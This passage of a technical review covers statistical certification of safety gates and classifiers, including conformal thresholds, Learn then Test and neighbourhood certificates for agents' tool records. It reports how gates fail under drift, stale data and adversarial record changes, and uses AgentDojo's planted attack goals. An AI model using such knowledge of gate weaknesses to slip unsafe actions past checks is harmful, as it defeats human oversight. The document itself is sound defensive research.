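An estimated threshold is set where the measured error just meets the target, so the true error can be above or below the target. For the false-allow rate, the chance that the true error exceeds the target can be calculated exactly. Suppose an operator has 1,000 harmful calibration cases and a 1% target. The most permissive threshold that meets the target on these cases allows ten of them, so it sits at the eleventh lowest harmful score. The correct threshold is the unknown score below which exactly 1% of all harmful cases fall. The operator's threshold is higher than the correct one if ten or fewer calibration cases score below the correct one. On average ten do, and the chance of ten or fewer is about 58%. More data makes the excess error smaller, but the true error still exceeds the target about half the time (about 53% with 10,000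 harmful cases).

The error rate among accepted cases is harder to analyse because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Brom therefore tested the heuristic estimate of "about half" by experiment. The models in the audit take a short user request and return a probability for each of five intents. The software acts on the top answer if its probability is above a threshold and otherwise passes the request to a person. An error here means that the model assigned the wrong intent, not that the request was harmful. The promise concerns the share of accepted answers that are correct.

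Each test treats 2,000 requests as the whole population. It draws 1,000 of them at random with replacement, sets a threshold on the draw, and calculates the accuracy of the accepted answers over all 2,000. The data are therefore exchangeable by construction. Brom repeated this 10,000 times for each model and rule. Jev is a commercial model and Laya an open-weight one. With a target of 99% accuracy, four of the comparisons came out as follows:

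| Model and language | Estimated threshold: trials failed | Estimated threshold: requests decided | Learn then Test: trials failed | Learn then Test: requests decided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Laya, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 40.8% | 95% | 1.9% | 85% |
| Jev, Portuguese | 38.6% | 85% | 1.4% | 34% |
| Jev, English | 48.7% | 88% | 1.7% | 45% |
| Laya, not fine-tuned, English | 53.3% | 50% | 1.1% | 6% |

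The estimated threshold failed in 39% to 53% of trials wherever the target restricted what the gate could accept. Learn then Test, which tests thresholds in a fixed order with a binomial bound, failed in at most 3.2%. The choice of rule doesn't matter when the target is easy to meet. Fine-tuned Laya is right on about 97% of all the Portuguese requests, so at a 95% target every rule accepted nearly everything and none failed.

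The certified rule reduces coverage slightly for fine-tuned Laya and greatly for Jev. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and about three-quarters of its answers get exactly 1.00. No threshold can separate those answers, so the rule certifies either all of them or no answers at all. In one half of the Portuguese data, 724 of the 728 answers at 1.00 were correct, which meets the 99% target, but a calibration sample often contains too many errors for the rule to certify them.

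A rule that certifies nothing can't violate its guarantee, and Brom counts such trials as successes. The failure rates are therefore informative only alongside the share of requests decided. Selection with guaranteed risk, the method that divides its failure allowance among the steps of a binary search, failed in at most 0.4% of trials. But at the 99% target it decided only about one request in 1,000 for the version of Laya in the last row.

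With 250 calibration requests, no certified rule could support a 99% target for any model, since that takes nearly 300 accepted answers even if all are correct. The estimated threshold was still set for that target, and missed it in 50% to 65% of trials. Across 190 evaluations that covered more languages and subject areas, all with exchangeable data, the estimated threshold's failure rate was above 5% in 147, while Learn then Test's was at most 5% in all 190.

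The audit also tested a rule that keeps the most permissive passing threshold, even if a stricter one failed. The rule uses a Bayesian lower bound that is almost the same as the binomial one. On average, it decided more requests than Learn then Test in 128 of the 190 evaluations and fewer in none. But it has no guarantee, and in one evaluation, with Laya calibrated in Armenian, it failed in 5.5% of trials. The risk of failure is greatest where the more permissive threshold accepts far more cases than the stricter one. An operator can check for this by running both searches on the calibration set.

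Compared with the estimated threshold, this rule required about 14 extra reviews for each wrong action it prevented with fine-tuned Laya, and 78 to 92 with Jev. Under the losses used earlier (100 for a false allow and 1 for a review), the extra reviews would be worthwhile in both cases, though only barely for Jev.

### How much coverage each bound certifies

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026), a preprint about detectors of faulty machines and AI-generated images, compares an estimated threshold with three certified ones. Its error rate is the share of accepted cases that are errors, which corresponds to the share of allowed cases that are harmful. Zhou and Wang call the maximum acceptable error rate the budget, and a certified threshold's error rate may exceed it in at most 10% of trials.

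The main experiment uses bell curves like those in the section on decision theory, but with the two means 1.5 standard deviations apart instead of 3. Each trial has 200 calibration cases and 5,000 test cases from the same distribution, so the data are exchangeable. Zhou and Wang ran 100 trials per setting. The table gives the average coverage, which here means the share of cases accepted:

| Harmful cases in traffic | Budget | Estimated threshold (trials over budget) | Hoeffding | Betting | Clopper-Pearson |
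|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5% | 84.7% (49%) | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 98.2% (9%) | 0% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 99.4% (0%) | 76.2% | 96.9% | 98.7% |
| 30% | 5% | 40.1% (73%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 83.1% (59%) | 0% | 43.6% | 48.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 16.8% (70%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 45.4% (54%) | 0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |

At the 5% budget, estimated thresholds exceeded the budget in 49% to 73% of trials. The rates above one half are probably due to the search, which tries 200 thresholds and picks the most permissive one that appears to meet the budget, so a threshold that is too permissive can pass by luck. When 30% of cases are harmful, the threshold that exactly meets a 5% budget accepts about 35% of traffic, but the estimated thresholds accepted 40% on average.

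The certified rules never exceeded the budget in these trials, but they lost much of the available coverage. With 30% harmful cases and a 20% budget, the exact threshold accepts about 83% of traffic, while the Clopper-Pearson bound certified only 48%. The betting bound came close to Clopper-Pearson throughout. It also handles errors that vary in size, whereas Clopper-Pearson applies only to yes-or-no errors.

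The Hoeffding bound certified nothing in eight of the nine settings that Zhou and Wang tried. Its margin depends only on the number of accepted cases, so a nearly perfect detector gets the same margin as a poor one. The rules here also divide the 10% failure allowance equally among 200 candidate thresholds. To certify a 10% budget, the Hoeffding bound then needs 380 accepted cases without an error, more than the whole calibration set, while Clopper-Pearson needs 73. At a 5% budget, they need 1,520 and 149 respectively.

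Coverage in the table is low partly because the allowance is divided among the thresholds. If the thresholds were tested in a fixed order, the Clopper-Pearson bound could certify a 10% budget from 22 accepted cases with no errors, and a 5% budget from 45. With that bound, 200 cases may therefore support higher coverage than the table shows.

Real detectors gave the same pattern when the researchers split the data at random. The machine data contain 1,400 sound clips, half of them anomalous, from seven types of machine, and the image data contain 800 real images and 700 fakes from seven generators. Over 50 half-and-half splits, which keep the two halves exchangeable, estimated thresholds exceeded their budgets in 20% to 68% of the machine splits and 34% to 52% of the image splits, while certified thresholds did so in at most 2%. At a 20% budget, thresholds certified with the Clopper-Pearson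 bound accepted about 10% of images and almost no machine sounds, because the sound detectors only weakly separated normal clips from anomalous ones.

### Too few harmful cases

Safety benchmarks often contain far fewer harmful cases than these trials used. Ray's calibration of 23 judges used 35 harmful and 97 harmless instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. The harmful instructions are goals that an attacker tries to plant in an agent's input. The judges scored only the text of the instructions, not actual tool calls. Ray split the set in half at random 500 times, each time setting a conformal threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The target limits the false-allow rate, which is the share of harmful instructions that a judge allows.

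A half contains 17 or 18 harmful instructions. With 17, conformal risk control requires (*k* + 1)/18 to be no higher than the target, where *k* is the number of false allows on the calibration half:

| False allows on the calibration half | (*k* + 1)/18 | Meets 5%? | Meets 10%? | Meets 20%? |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 11.1% | no | no | yes |
| 2 | 16.7% | no | no | yes |
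| 3 | 22.2% | no | no | no |

This is why all 23 judges blocked everything at the 5% target. A half needs at least 19 harmful instructions to meet it.

At the 10% target, the rule allows no false allows on the calibration half, so the lowest-scoring harmful instruction sets the threshold. A threshold at the lowest of 17 distinct scores would miss 5.6% of the remaining harmful instructions on average, but Gemma-2-9B's gates missed only 1.0%. This suggests that several harmful instructions share the lowest score, which would make the threshold stricter than the target requires. These gates blocked 78% of harmless instructions, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 90%.

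At a 20% target, the measured miss rate was 13.8%, but its upper confidence limit was 26.4%. Of the 92 combinations of judge and target, 24 blocked everything and 26 had an upper limit within the target. In the other 42, as in the first example, the measured rate met the target but the upper limit exceeded it.

A high-confidence certificate would have been even harder to obtain. With no false allows among 17 harmful instructions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-allow rate is 16%, and with none among all 35 it is 8%.

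More cases would make a 5% target possible but wouldn't necessarily make the gate useful. Ray also tried AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. At a 10% target, eight judges blocked between 32% and 84% of the harmless tasks. On Ray's own set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge met the same target while blocking only 3% of harmless calls. The difference probably reflects how well the judges separate harmful from harmless cases in each set.

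Random splits make the halves exchangeable, but they don't show whether an agent's real proposals resemble the benchmark. Ray also reran AgentDojo with a live gate, where a block changes what the agent proposes next.

A calibration set of the minimum size will often fail to certify a good gate. That size is enough only if the gate makes no errors on the set, and even a good gate makes some errors. Suppose its true false-allow rate is 0.5% and the target is 1%. With 299 harmful cases, the operator can certify the gate only if it allows none of them, and the chance of that is 22%.

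The preprint *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate's availability as the chance of obtaining it. To calculate this, they find the largest number of errors that still passes the exact binomial test, then the probability that a gate with a given true error rate makes no more errors than that. The error rate is the share of served cases, those the gate decides itself, that are wrong. The calculation assumes that certification cases are independent draws from the traffic the gate will face, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

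Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the true error rate is 5%. An operator then needs 179 served cases for an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate at 95% confidence. If none of the served cases contains an error, 29 are enough. The number needed depends mostly on how far the true error rate is below the target. A gate that certifies 50 groups at once needs 450 served cases per group when the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 when it is 9%.

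### New cases that differ from the calibration set

Random splits show that the certified rules work when their assumptions hold. A deployed gate may receive cases unlike those it was calibrated on, and a certified threshold can then fail as often as an estimated one.

Zhou and Wang tested this by leaving whole groups out of calibration. For images, they calibrated on real images and the output of four generators, then tested on real images and the output of the three remaining generators. The Clopper-Pearson threshold exceeded a 10% budget in 2% of trials and a 20% budget in 6%, both within the 10% of trials allowed. For machine sounds, leaving machine types out of calibration raised the failure rate at a 40% budget from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% for three of the four scoring methods.

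The failures depended on which groups were missing from the calibration set. In a longer run of 100 image trials with a 20% budget, the threshold never failed when the test set contained at most one of the three generators whose fakes were hardest to detect. It failed in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. For one sound detector, nearly all the failures came from one machine type, valves. The certificate bounded the average over the calibration groups, and a test set with more of the hard groups has a higher average.

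A simple remedy is to compute a threshold for each calibration group and use the strictest. In synthetic trials with six dissimilar groups, this cut the Clopper-Pearson failure rate at a 10% budget from 27% to 1%, but also cut coverage from 62% to 2%. The remedy still gives no guarantee for a group missing from calibration, since that group may be harder than any of those used.

Brom found that much smaller changes can invalidate a certificate. The audit applied thresholds set on the original requests to about 3,000 new requests per language from the same dataset. The certified rules still worked in four of six comparisons. But fine-tuned Laya was right on 96.5% of the new Portuguese requests, down from 97.5%, and Learn then Test failed to meet its 99% guarantee in 30% of trials. The drop may be because the original sample contained near-duplicates of training requests.

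Typing errors had a larger effect. After calibration on clean text, the 95% guarantee failed for fine-tuned Laya in 11 of 12 tests with typos or mixed noise, with failure rates of 95% to 100%, and for Jev in 9 of 12, with rates of 13% to 81%. No certified rule did better than the others in these tests, because the accuracy of accepted answers had fallen below the target at the chosen thresholds.

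After calibration in English, Jev also met a 95% accuracy target in only eight of 51 other languages and regional variants. Its expected calibration error was at most 3% in all 51, so well-calibrated probabilities did not ensure that it met the target. At that target, the gate accepted more than 99% of requests in English, and it met the target elsewhere only where accuracy fell by less than about one percentage point. An operator can estimate this margin in advance by comparing the certified gate's accuracy with the target.

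### Cases on which experts disagree

Even when the data are exchangeable and the average guarantee holds, the error rate can be much higher for a recognisable kind of case. The preprint *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies a program that checks a surgeon's view during gallbladder removal. Before placing the first clip, the surgeon should expose the anatomy well enough to avoid cutting the bile duct. The program either confirms that the view is sufficient or flags it for the surgeon to verify. A false confirmation corresponds to a false allow by a safety classifier.

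Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video. A video counts as sufficient if a majority marked each of three anatomical criteria. The researchers call an insufficient video disputed if one of its three experts marked all the criteria. They used 700 videos for development and calibration. Of these, 495 were insufficient, including 135 that were disputed. The researchers fixed the thresholds before downloading the labels of 300 test videos.

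The standard threshold used conformal calibration to keep the average rate of false confirmations among insufficient videos at or below 10%. The certified threshold used exact binomial tests to limit that rate to 10% with 90% confidence, overall and among disputed videos. It also had to pass tests for six groups of videos defined by equipment vendor or country, and a test for confirmations that came before the view was sufficient.

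| Test result | Standard threshold | Certified threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Insufficient videos confirmed | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) |
| Disputed videos confirmed | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 2 of 39 (5.1%) |
| Other insufficient videos confirmed | 17 of 199 (8.5%) | 5 of 199 (2.5%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |

The standard threshold's average error rate was close to the 10% target, but its error rate on disputed videos was about twice that. A score that tracks expert opinion tends to be higher for disputed videos than for videos all three experts rejected. When the threshold is set to meet an average error rate, the errors fall on the insufficient videos with the highest scores, and many of those are disputed.

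Xiang and colleagues prove that, under a model in which each panel is a random draw from the pool, the rule that confirms the largest share of sufficient videos at a given average false-confirmation rate also confirms the largest share of disputed ones. For example, if 27% of insufficient videos are disputed and the average false-confirmation rate is 10%, a rate of 6% on the undisputed videos means a rate of 21% on the disputed ones. If better recognition halves the 6% to 3%, the disputed rate can rise to 29%, because the threshold can become more permissive and still meet the average. Across 11 scoring methods on the development data, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, but the association was statistically uncertain.

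A margin for sampling error isn't enough if it applies only to the average. On development data, a high-confidence bound on the overall rate lowered false confirmations of disputed videos only from 21% to 18%, so those videos needed their own test. This works even though the program can't tell during surgery whether experts would disagree, because the certified rule uses those labels only in calibration and then applies a single threshold to every video.

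Each test can also use the full 10% failure allowance. A bad threshold has an error rate above the limit for at least one group, and it must pass that group's test to be certified, which happens at most 10% of the time. Requiring every test to pass does make the threshold stricter. On development data, on-time confirmations were at 33% when only the overall rate was certified, and adding the test for disputed videos reduced them to 11%.

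A program that confirms a disputed video agrees with one expert against two. This may not be an error, because a different panel might have judged the video sufficient. Xiang and colleagues estimate from a fitted model that a new panel would reject 57% of the disputed videos that a recogniser of similar accuracy confirms under the standard rule. This estimate supports treating most of these confirmations as errors, but it depends on the model, because three votes per video are too few to establish the figure alone.

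The test doesn't prove that the certified rule meets its 10% target, because two false confirmations in 39 disputed videos give an upper confidence limit of 15%. The data were also not fully exchangeable. Disputed videos made up 16% of insufficient videos in the test set and 27% in the development set, and videos from the same hospital are not independent. The researchers also combined five versions of the scoring model in a way that the proof doesn't cover. They removed this last problem by calibrating each version only on videos it had not been trained on, and the counts were still eight and two.

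The certified threshold also didn't make confirmations more trustworthy. Seven of the 15 videos the program confirmed under it were insufficient, compared with 25 of 54 under the standard threshold. The false-allow rate fell by almost three-quarters, but the program also confirmed far fewer sufficient videos, so the harmful share of allows (the share of confirmed videos that were insufficient) remained nearly half. On the development data, no threshold could be certified to keep that share at or below 30%.

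### Certifying many groups

The disputed videos needed their own certificate, and an operator might want one for every tool or type of harm. If each group has its own threshold, every certificate is another chance to be wrong, so the groups have to share the failure allowance. Priye and colleagues find that this sharing requires relatively few extra served cases per group. In their example with a true error rate of 5%, the number per group rises from 179 for one group to 287 for five, 450 for 50 and 600 for 500. The total grows much faster, reaching 22,500 served cases for 50 groups.

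When there are too few cases, an operator can merge groups before certifying them. Priye and colleagues tested a planner that searches for the merger that would certify the most traffic for a given number of groups. In synthetic tests, when given the true error rates, the planner certified 15.7 percentage points more traffic on average than a merger that gave the groups similar numbers of cases. With error rates estimated from data, the gain fell to 0.5 points. The planner tended to select groupings that looked good by chance, just as choosing a threshold by estimate tends to select one that passed by chance.

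Using one part of the planning data to propose groupings and another to choose among them raised the average gain to 6.0 points. Much of that gain came from comparing against a weak baseline. Against groupings that balanced the number of cases in random order, the gain was 2.1 points on average and zero at the median. The certificates remained valid throughout because the final test used separate data.

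A certificate for a merged group of tools covers the group's overall error rate, not each tool's. If two tools that handle equal traffic have error rates of 2% and 14%, the merged group has a rate of 8% and can meet a 10% target, even though the second tool alone can't. An operator who cares about each tool therefore gains little from a merged certificate, even if it covers more traffic.

### Certificates that reward inaction or coarse labels

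A low error rate can also come from rarely acting or from counting mistakes as correct. Li's preprint *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) analyses both problems in the triage of security alerts, where a model assigns each alert to an attack technique or leaves it for an analyst. The certified quantity is the share of all attack alerts, including those left for an analyst, that are automatically assigned to the wrong technique.

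This rate is the share of alerts on which the system acts multiplied by its error rate when it acts. A system that never acts therefore has a rate of zero, and one that acts on 5% of alerts meets a 5% target even if all its answers are wrong. Li noticed the problem when a conventional classifier met its target in one training run without automating any alerts. Retraining it with 20 random seeds did not reproduce the result, but the definition still allows it.

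Coarse labels can hide errors in a similar way. Attack techniques belong to broader categories called tactics, so a model that mistakes one technique for another under the same tactic still gets the tactic right. Li proves that the original classifier's errors always divide into three parts: wrong automatic answers, errors on alerts left for analysts, and errors that the coarser labels count as correct. In the extreme case, a system can identify every tactic correctly while getting every technique wrong.

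Coarse labels are a problem only when techniques under the same tactic require different responses, because a certificate for the tactic then doesn't show whether the system chose the right response.

Li requires a minimum action rate as well as a maximum error rate, which rules out a system that meets the error limit by never acting. If wrong automatic answers make up at most 5% of alerts and the system acts on at least 80%, then it answers at least 75% of alerts correctly, and at most 6.25% of its automatic answers are wrong. The operator also has to certify the action rate on separate data, which needs no labels. With 1,000 alerts and 95% confidence, Li's bound is about 4 percentage points below the measured rate, so the system would have to act on about 84% of those alerts to certify a rate of 80%.

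The experiments covered six language models, three datasets and four error targets, or 72 combinations. Each calibration used 200 attack alerts, and the test sets had 226 to 1,779 alerts. Li split each dataset at random five times, balancing the attack types in the calibration sample, so the calibration and test sets were close to exchangeable. In 65 of the 72 combinations, the error rate stayed within the target on all five splits. At the 5% target, the systems answered 83.4% of alerts correctly on average.

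Some overruns are normal because conformal calibration limits only the average error rate. They occurred less often than the near-half rate calculated earlier for a tight threshold, and the design explains at least part of the difference. The method keeps every technique that remains plausible and acts only when one is left. The proven limit applies to how often the correct technique drops out of that set, including on alerts that go to an analyst, so cases where the system does nothing use up part of the error allowance.

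Li also calculated whether a different threshold could fix a low action rate. The system acts on an alert only if the threshold falls between the probabilities of the two most likely techniques, so unlabelled alerts are enough to calculate the highest action rate any threshold allows. By this measure, all 18 model-dataset pairs could reach 50%. But two of the three pairs that answered the fewest alerts correctly could reach 50% only by exceeding the error target, which can be discovered only with labelled data. The third could have reached 50% within the target at another threshold.

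The main datasets contain only four techniques, each under a different tactic, so they give little evidence about coarse labels. In a further test that grouped finer attack subtypes into these four techniques, the coarse labels hid a small number of errors.

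## Controlled experiments: checking one input against checking its neighbourhood

A certified threshold limits how often a gate errs over many cases, but the gate still decides each case from one record, which may be stale or carry the wrong label. A neighbourhood certificate guards against errors in that record. Delattre and colleagues, who call their gate CAGE, report the most detailed tests for agents.

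### Separate checks and the joint check

CAGE reads the records that tools return to an agent. A record contains labels, such as the source of a risk score, and numbers, such as the score itself. Its neighbourhood is every record that differs from it in at most *d* labels and whose numbers, taken together, are within a distance *ε* of its own. Most of the experiments use *d* = 1 and *ε* = 0.10, after rescaling the numbers so that the same distance can apply to amounts, scores and delays.

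In the payment example, a score of 0.46 is safe if it has drifted by up to 0.10 or if it really came from a sanctions screen, but not if both are true. A gate that checks the two errors separately approves the payment. Its drift check passes scores up to 0.50, which is the credit-check limit of 0.60 minus the drift. Its source check passes scores up to 0.52, the limit for sanctions screens. But a payment is safe under both errors only if its score is at most 0.42, so separate checks wrongly pass every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. Delattre and colleagues prove that the width of this range is the smaller of the drift (0.10) and the difference between the two limits (0.08).

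The pattern also held on real card transactions when the shift varied and the drift stayed at 0.10. The share of cases in the gap rose from 1.1% with a shift of 0.02 to 4.0% with a shift of 0.15. It was still 4.0% with a shift of 0.30, because by then the drift was the smaller of the two.

In this two-source example, the joint check makes the same decisions as a point classifier with a stricter threshold of 0.42. Whichever label the record carries, the other might be the true one, so the gate only allows scores up to 0.42. The neighbourhood calculation adds a proof that this threshold is strict enough for the assumed errors. With several labels and numbers, the necessary margin varies from record to record, and a single stricter threshold usually can't reproduce it.

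### Why a sound gate must refuse cases near the boundary

A gate is sound for a neighbourhood if it allows a record only when every record in that neighbourhood is safe. Delattre and colleagues prove that any such gate must refuse all records closer than *ε* to an unsafe one:

1. For each plausible set of labels, find the smallest change in the numbers that would make the action unsafe. The smallest of these changes is the record's margin. For the payment, it is 0.52 − 0.46 = 0.06.
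2. If the margin is less than *ε*, the neighbourhood contains an unsafe record.
3. A sound gate never allows a record whose neighbourhood contains an unsafe one, so it must refuse.

The proof makes no assumption about how the gate works, so using a more capable model can't avoid these refusals. The result follows almost directly from the definition of soundness, but it is useful because it limits coverage to the share of records with a margin of at least *ε*. A sound gate can't allow a larger share of traffic than that.

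An operator who wants to allow more has to reduce the uncertainty. Verifying the source label would raise the limit in the payment example from 0.42 to 0.50, and fetching a fresh score would raise it to 0.52. Either step would be enough for the gate to approve the payment at 0.46. Without either step, the gate refuses the payment even if the record is accurate and the payment is harmless.

### Certifying the policy or only a learned gate

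CAGE has three versions, which use different methods to check the numbers. All three go through the plausible labels one by one, which is practical because a record typically has 8 to 18 label combinations within one change.

The exact version works when the policy is a written rule made of linear inequalities, such as *w*·*x* ≤ *b*, where *x* is the list of numbers in the record and *w* gives their weights. Within a distance *ε* of the record, the left side is at most *w*·*x* + *ε*‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. The gate checks that this maximum is no greater than *b* for every plausible set of labels. For example, if the weights are 3 and 4, the length is 5, so a distance of 0.10 requires a margin of 0.5. The check takes under a microsecond for a simple threshold, and it agreed with an independent policy engine on all 200,000 test records.

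This version certifies that the action satisfies the written rule if the true record is in the neighbourhood. But an operator may have no written rule, only past cases with labels such as "fraud" and "not fraud". The other two versions use a gate trained on labelled cases, and they certify only that the gate's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

The Lipschitz version trains a network whose output can't change by more than the distance its input moves. An output above zero means "safe". If the output is above 0.10 for every plausible set of labels, an input drift of up to 0.10 can't bring it down to zero, so the answer stays "safe" throughout the neighbourhood.

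Randomized smoothing works with any trained gate, because it only needs the gate's answers. It adds random noise to the numbers many times and estimates the share *p* of noisy copies that the gate calls safe. A small change in the record can change this share only by a limited amount. At any record within distance *ε*, the share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *ε*/*σ*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *t*. Delattre and colleagues set both *ε* and *σ* to 0.10 and require at least 90% throughout the neighbourhood. The share at the observed record then has to be about 98.9%, plus a margin for sampling error.

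More noisy copies reduce that margin. On one set of policies, when the number of copies rose from 2,000 to 10,000 per set of labels, the gate allowed 23–32% of robustly safe cases (those whose whole neighbourhood is safe), up from 13–19%. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, used smoothing for a different purpose, to stop a model's answers from revealing details of its input. They too found that more samples widened the range of inputs with the same answer. Accuracy also rose, but each query took more computation.

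Smoothing relies on sampling, so each of its certificates also has a small chance of being wrong, which CAGE limits to 0.1% per decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the union bound on the chance of any error reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything about the whole run. On the finance task, limiting the total chance of error to 1% over a million decisions cuts the share of robustly safe cases allowed from 12% to 0.5%. The Lipschitz certificate involves no sampling and doesn't weaken with the number of decisions.

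### The 6,032 cases that a sound gate must refuse

The main comparison uses 10,000 records based on card transactions from IEEE-CIS, a public fraud dataset. The researchers wrote a rule whose limit depends on the source of the score, and ran it in Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. They picked out the 6,032 records that were safe as observed but unsafe in some plausible version, all of which a sound gate has to refuse.

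| Gate | What it checks | Share allowed |
|---|---|---:|
| Exact rule | Observed record | 100% |
| Learned gate | Observed record | 99.3% |
| 32-billion-parameter judge | Observed record | 92% |
| The same judge, told to consider the worst case | Observed record and a description of its neighbourhood | 44% on average |
| CAGE, exact and smoothed | Neighbourhood | 0% |
| CAGE, Lipschitz | Neighbourhood | 1.5% |

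Much of this contrast is true by definition. The set contains only records that are safe as observed, so an exact check of the observed record must allow all of them. The exact neighbourhood gate must refuse all of them, also by definition, so its result confirms only that the program works. The 100% figure is not a false-allow rate for ordinary use, because approving one of these records is harmful only if the record is wrong. The set also contains a larger share of borderline cases than ordinary traffic. The exact gate clears 57% of natural transactions from the same dataset, so at most 43% of those could be such cases, compared with 60% here.

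The results for the language model judges don't follow from the definition. Telling the 32-billion-parameter judge which errors to consider lowered its average approval rate, but across three harmless rewordings of the instruction it approved anywhere from none of the cases to all of them. A stronger judge with 36 billion parameters approved 25.8% when it checked only the observed record. When told to consider the worst case, it approved about 61% under one wording, even with random sampling turned off, and none under the others. The comparison doesn't include how many robustly safe cases the judges approved, so a judge that refused everything would look as good as a certified gate.

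### A comparison at equal volume

A fairer test gives both kinds of gate the same coverage. Delattre and colleagues used the dataset's real fraud labels as the policy, which ruled out the exact version. They tested the gates on 3,000 transactions, 68 of them fraudulent. The certified gate allowed 37% of the traffic, and they limited a point gate to the same volume. An attacker could then alter each record within the declared neighbourhood.

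Under attack, the certified gate allowed 4.4% of the 68 frauds (about 3), and the point gate allowed 53.2% (about 36). The paper describes these figures as fraud in the "autonomous tranche", but they can't be shares of the 1,110 allowed cases (37% of 3,000), because 53.2% of those would be about 590 frauds, far more than 68. A point gate that allowed 80% of the traffic let through 92.7% of the frauds.

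The gates allowed equal volume, so the certified gate didn't do better simply by allowing less. But the attacks came from exactly the neighbourhood the certificate covers, and the result is based on few frauds. The experiment also doesn't show how much the certificate would help if records were mostly accurate and nobody was altering them.

The kind of certificate also made a large difference. In a related test on the same fraud labels, the smoothed gate certified 40% of the safe transactions and allowed 4.4% of frauds under attack. The Lipschitz gate certified 72% but allowed 41% of frauds, not much better than the roughly 48% for a point gate with matched utility. The underlying detector was weak, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.72, and a fraud that such a detector places well inside the safe region can receive a valid stability certificate.

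### Coverage and policy misfit

On natural traffic, the exact gate cleared 57% of the card transactions and 46% of decisions about server telemetry. The learned gates cleared 2–14%, but they were tested on different datasets with different policies, so these figures can't be compared directly. On one shared set of policies, the exact gate allowed every robustly safe case, while the Lipschitz gate allowed 27–37% and the smoothed gate, with 10,000 copies, 23–32%.

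Most of the Lipschitz gate's loss came from the small margins its network had learned. An exhaustive verifier, which determines whether any record in the neighbourhood changes the trained gate's answer, certified all the robustly safe cases for the same network. It took about 1.7 seconds per record, compared with 7–17 milliseconds for the Lipschitz test. For policies on computer operations, 0.85% of the verifier's approvals were unsafe under the actual policy, because the trained gate was wrong about them.

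The same kind of misfit explains the Lipschitz gate's 1.5% in the comparison above. That is about 90 of the 6,032 cases, but because the gate allowed few cases, 8.2% of those it allowed were unsafe in some plausible version. The network's answer was stable across each neighbourhood, as certified, but it did not match the policy. In another test the same method made no such errors, with an upper confidence limit of 2.2%. An operator therefore needs to measure how well the learned gate agrees with the policy separately for each use.

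Some of the paper's zero-error results are also weak evidence. In one test based on European payment rules, the gate allowed only eight cases, and finding no errors among them puts the upper limit on the error rate at 32%.

### Errors larger than the declared neighbourhood

To choose the neighbourhood, Delattre and colleagues injected seven kinds of fault into the software that assembles records. A wrong source, a wrong policy version, and a label that changed between reading and acting each altered one label and no numbers, so the neighbourhood always covered them. It covered only 13–18% of records with transposed fields, and at most 1% of those in which the cache returned another record's values. The gate relies on separate validation to catch these faults.

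The protection stops abruptly outside the neighbourhood. When the researchers let an attacker choose any drift up to 0.11 instead of 0.10, unsafe cases rose from zero to 4.6% of certified approvals in finance and 8.3% in system monitoring. With a second wrong label, the figures were 12.6% and 29.7%.

Stale data can cause the same failure without an attacker. On real card data, the 95th percentile of drift passed 0.10 after about 10 seconds. The probability that the whole system wrongly allowed a case was 1.8% with records up to a minute old, 3.4% at half an hour and 7.1% at 120 days. A finer measurement put this probability at 3–5% for records between 30 and 90 seconds old. The certified error rate stayed at zero throughout because it includes only errors inside the neighbourhood. Delattre and colleagues conclude that the system should recompute scores when it makes the decision.

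An attacker can also exploit the refusals. When simulated attackers sent cases close to the boundary, the share that the exact gate refused rose from 41% to 99%. No unsafe case got through within the neighbourhood, but almost every case needed a reviewer.

### From constructed cases to running systems

Separate checks also failed when agents could carry out their actions. In simulated finance tasks built around the gap between the checks, an agent with separate checks committed an unsafe approval in all 300 episodes, the same rate as with no gate. In monitoring tasks, the rate was 40% both with separate checks and with no gate. The joint check prevented all the unsafe actions in both sets, with an upper confidence limit of about 1.3% on the rate of unsafe actions. It still allowed agents to carry out privileged actions on 23% of clean finance cases and 12% of clean monitoring cases.

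The researchers also tested a rule they hadn't written, the income ceilings for a French social-housing scheme. The ceilings vary by geographic zone, so an applicant can qualify in one zone but not another. A point gate granted all 1,773 applications that passed the separate checks but failed the joint one, and the exact neighbourhood gate granted none of them.

This shows that real rules contain thresholds that depend on a label. But the zone describes the applicant, whereas the threshold in the payment example depends on which system produced the score. The researchers searched published descriptions of agent tools for limits that depend on the data source and found none documented among 31 candidates. It is therefore unknown how often the joint error occurs in deployed agents.

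### Earlier work on robust abstention

Research on image classifiers had already combined abstention with protection against altered inputs. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) studied a classifier that abstains whenever its input lies within a distance *γ* of the decision boundary. An attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the altered image instead of abstaining.

Their theorem describes the trade-off using the signed margin, an image's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the classifier gets the image wrong. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of images with a signed margin below *t*. On unaltered images, the classifier errs or abstains on a share *F*(*γ*). An attacker who can move images by a distance *ε* succeeds on at most *F*(*ε* − *γ*), because a successful attack has to cross the boundary and then the whole abstention band. Widening the band makes attacks harder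 but leaves more unaltered images undecided.

Laidlaw and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels.

| Abstention distance | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong under attack |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
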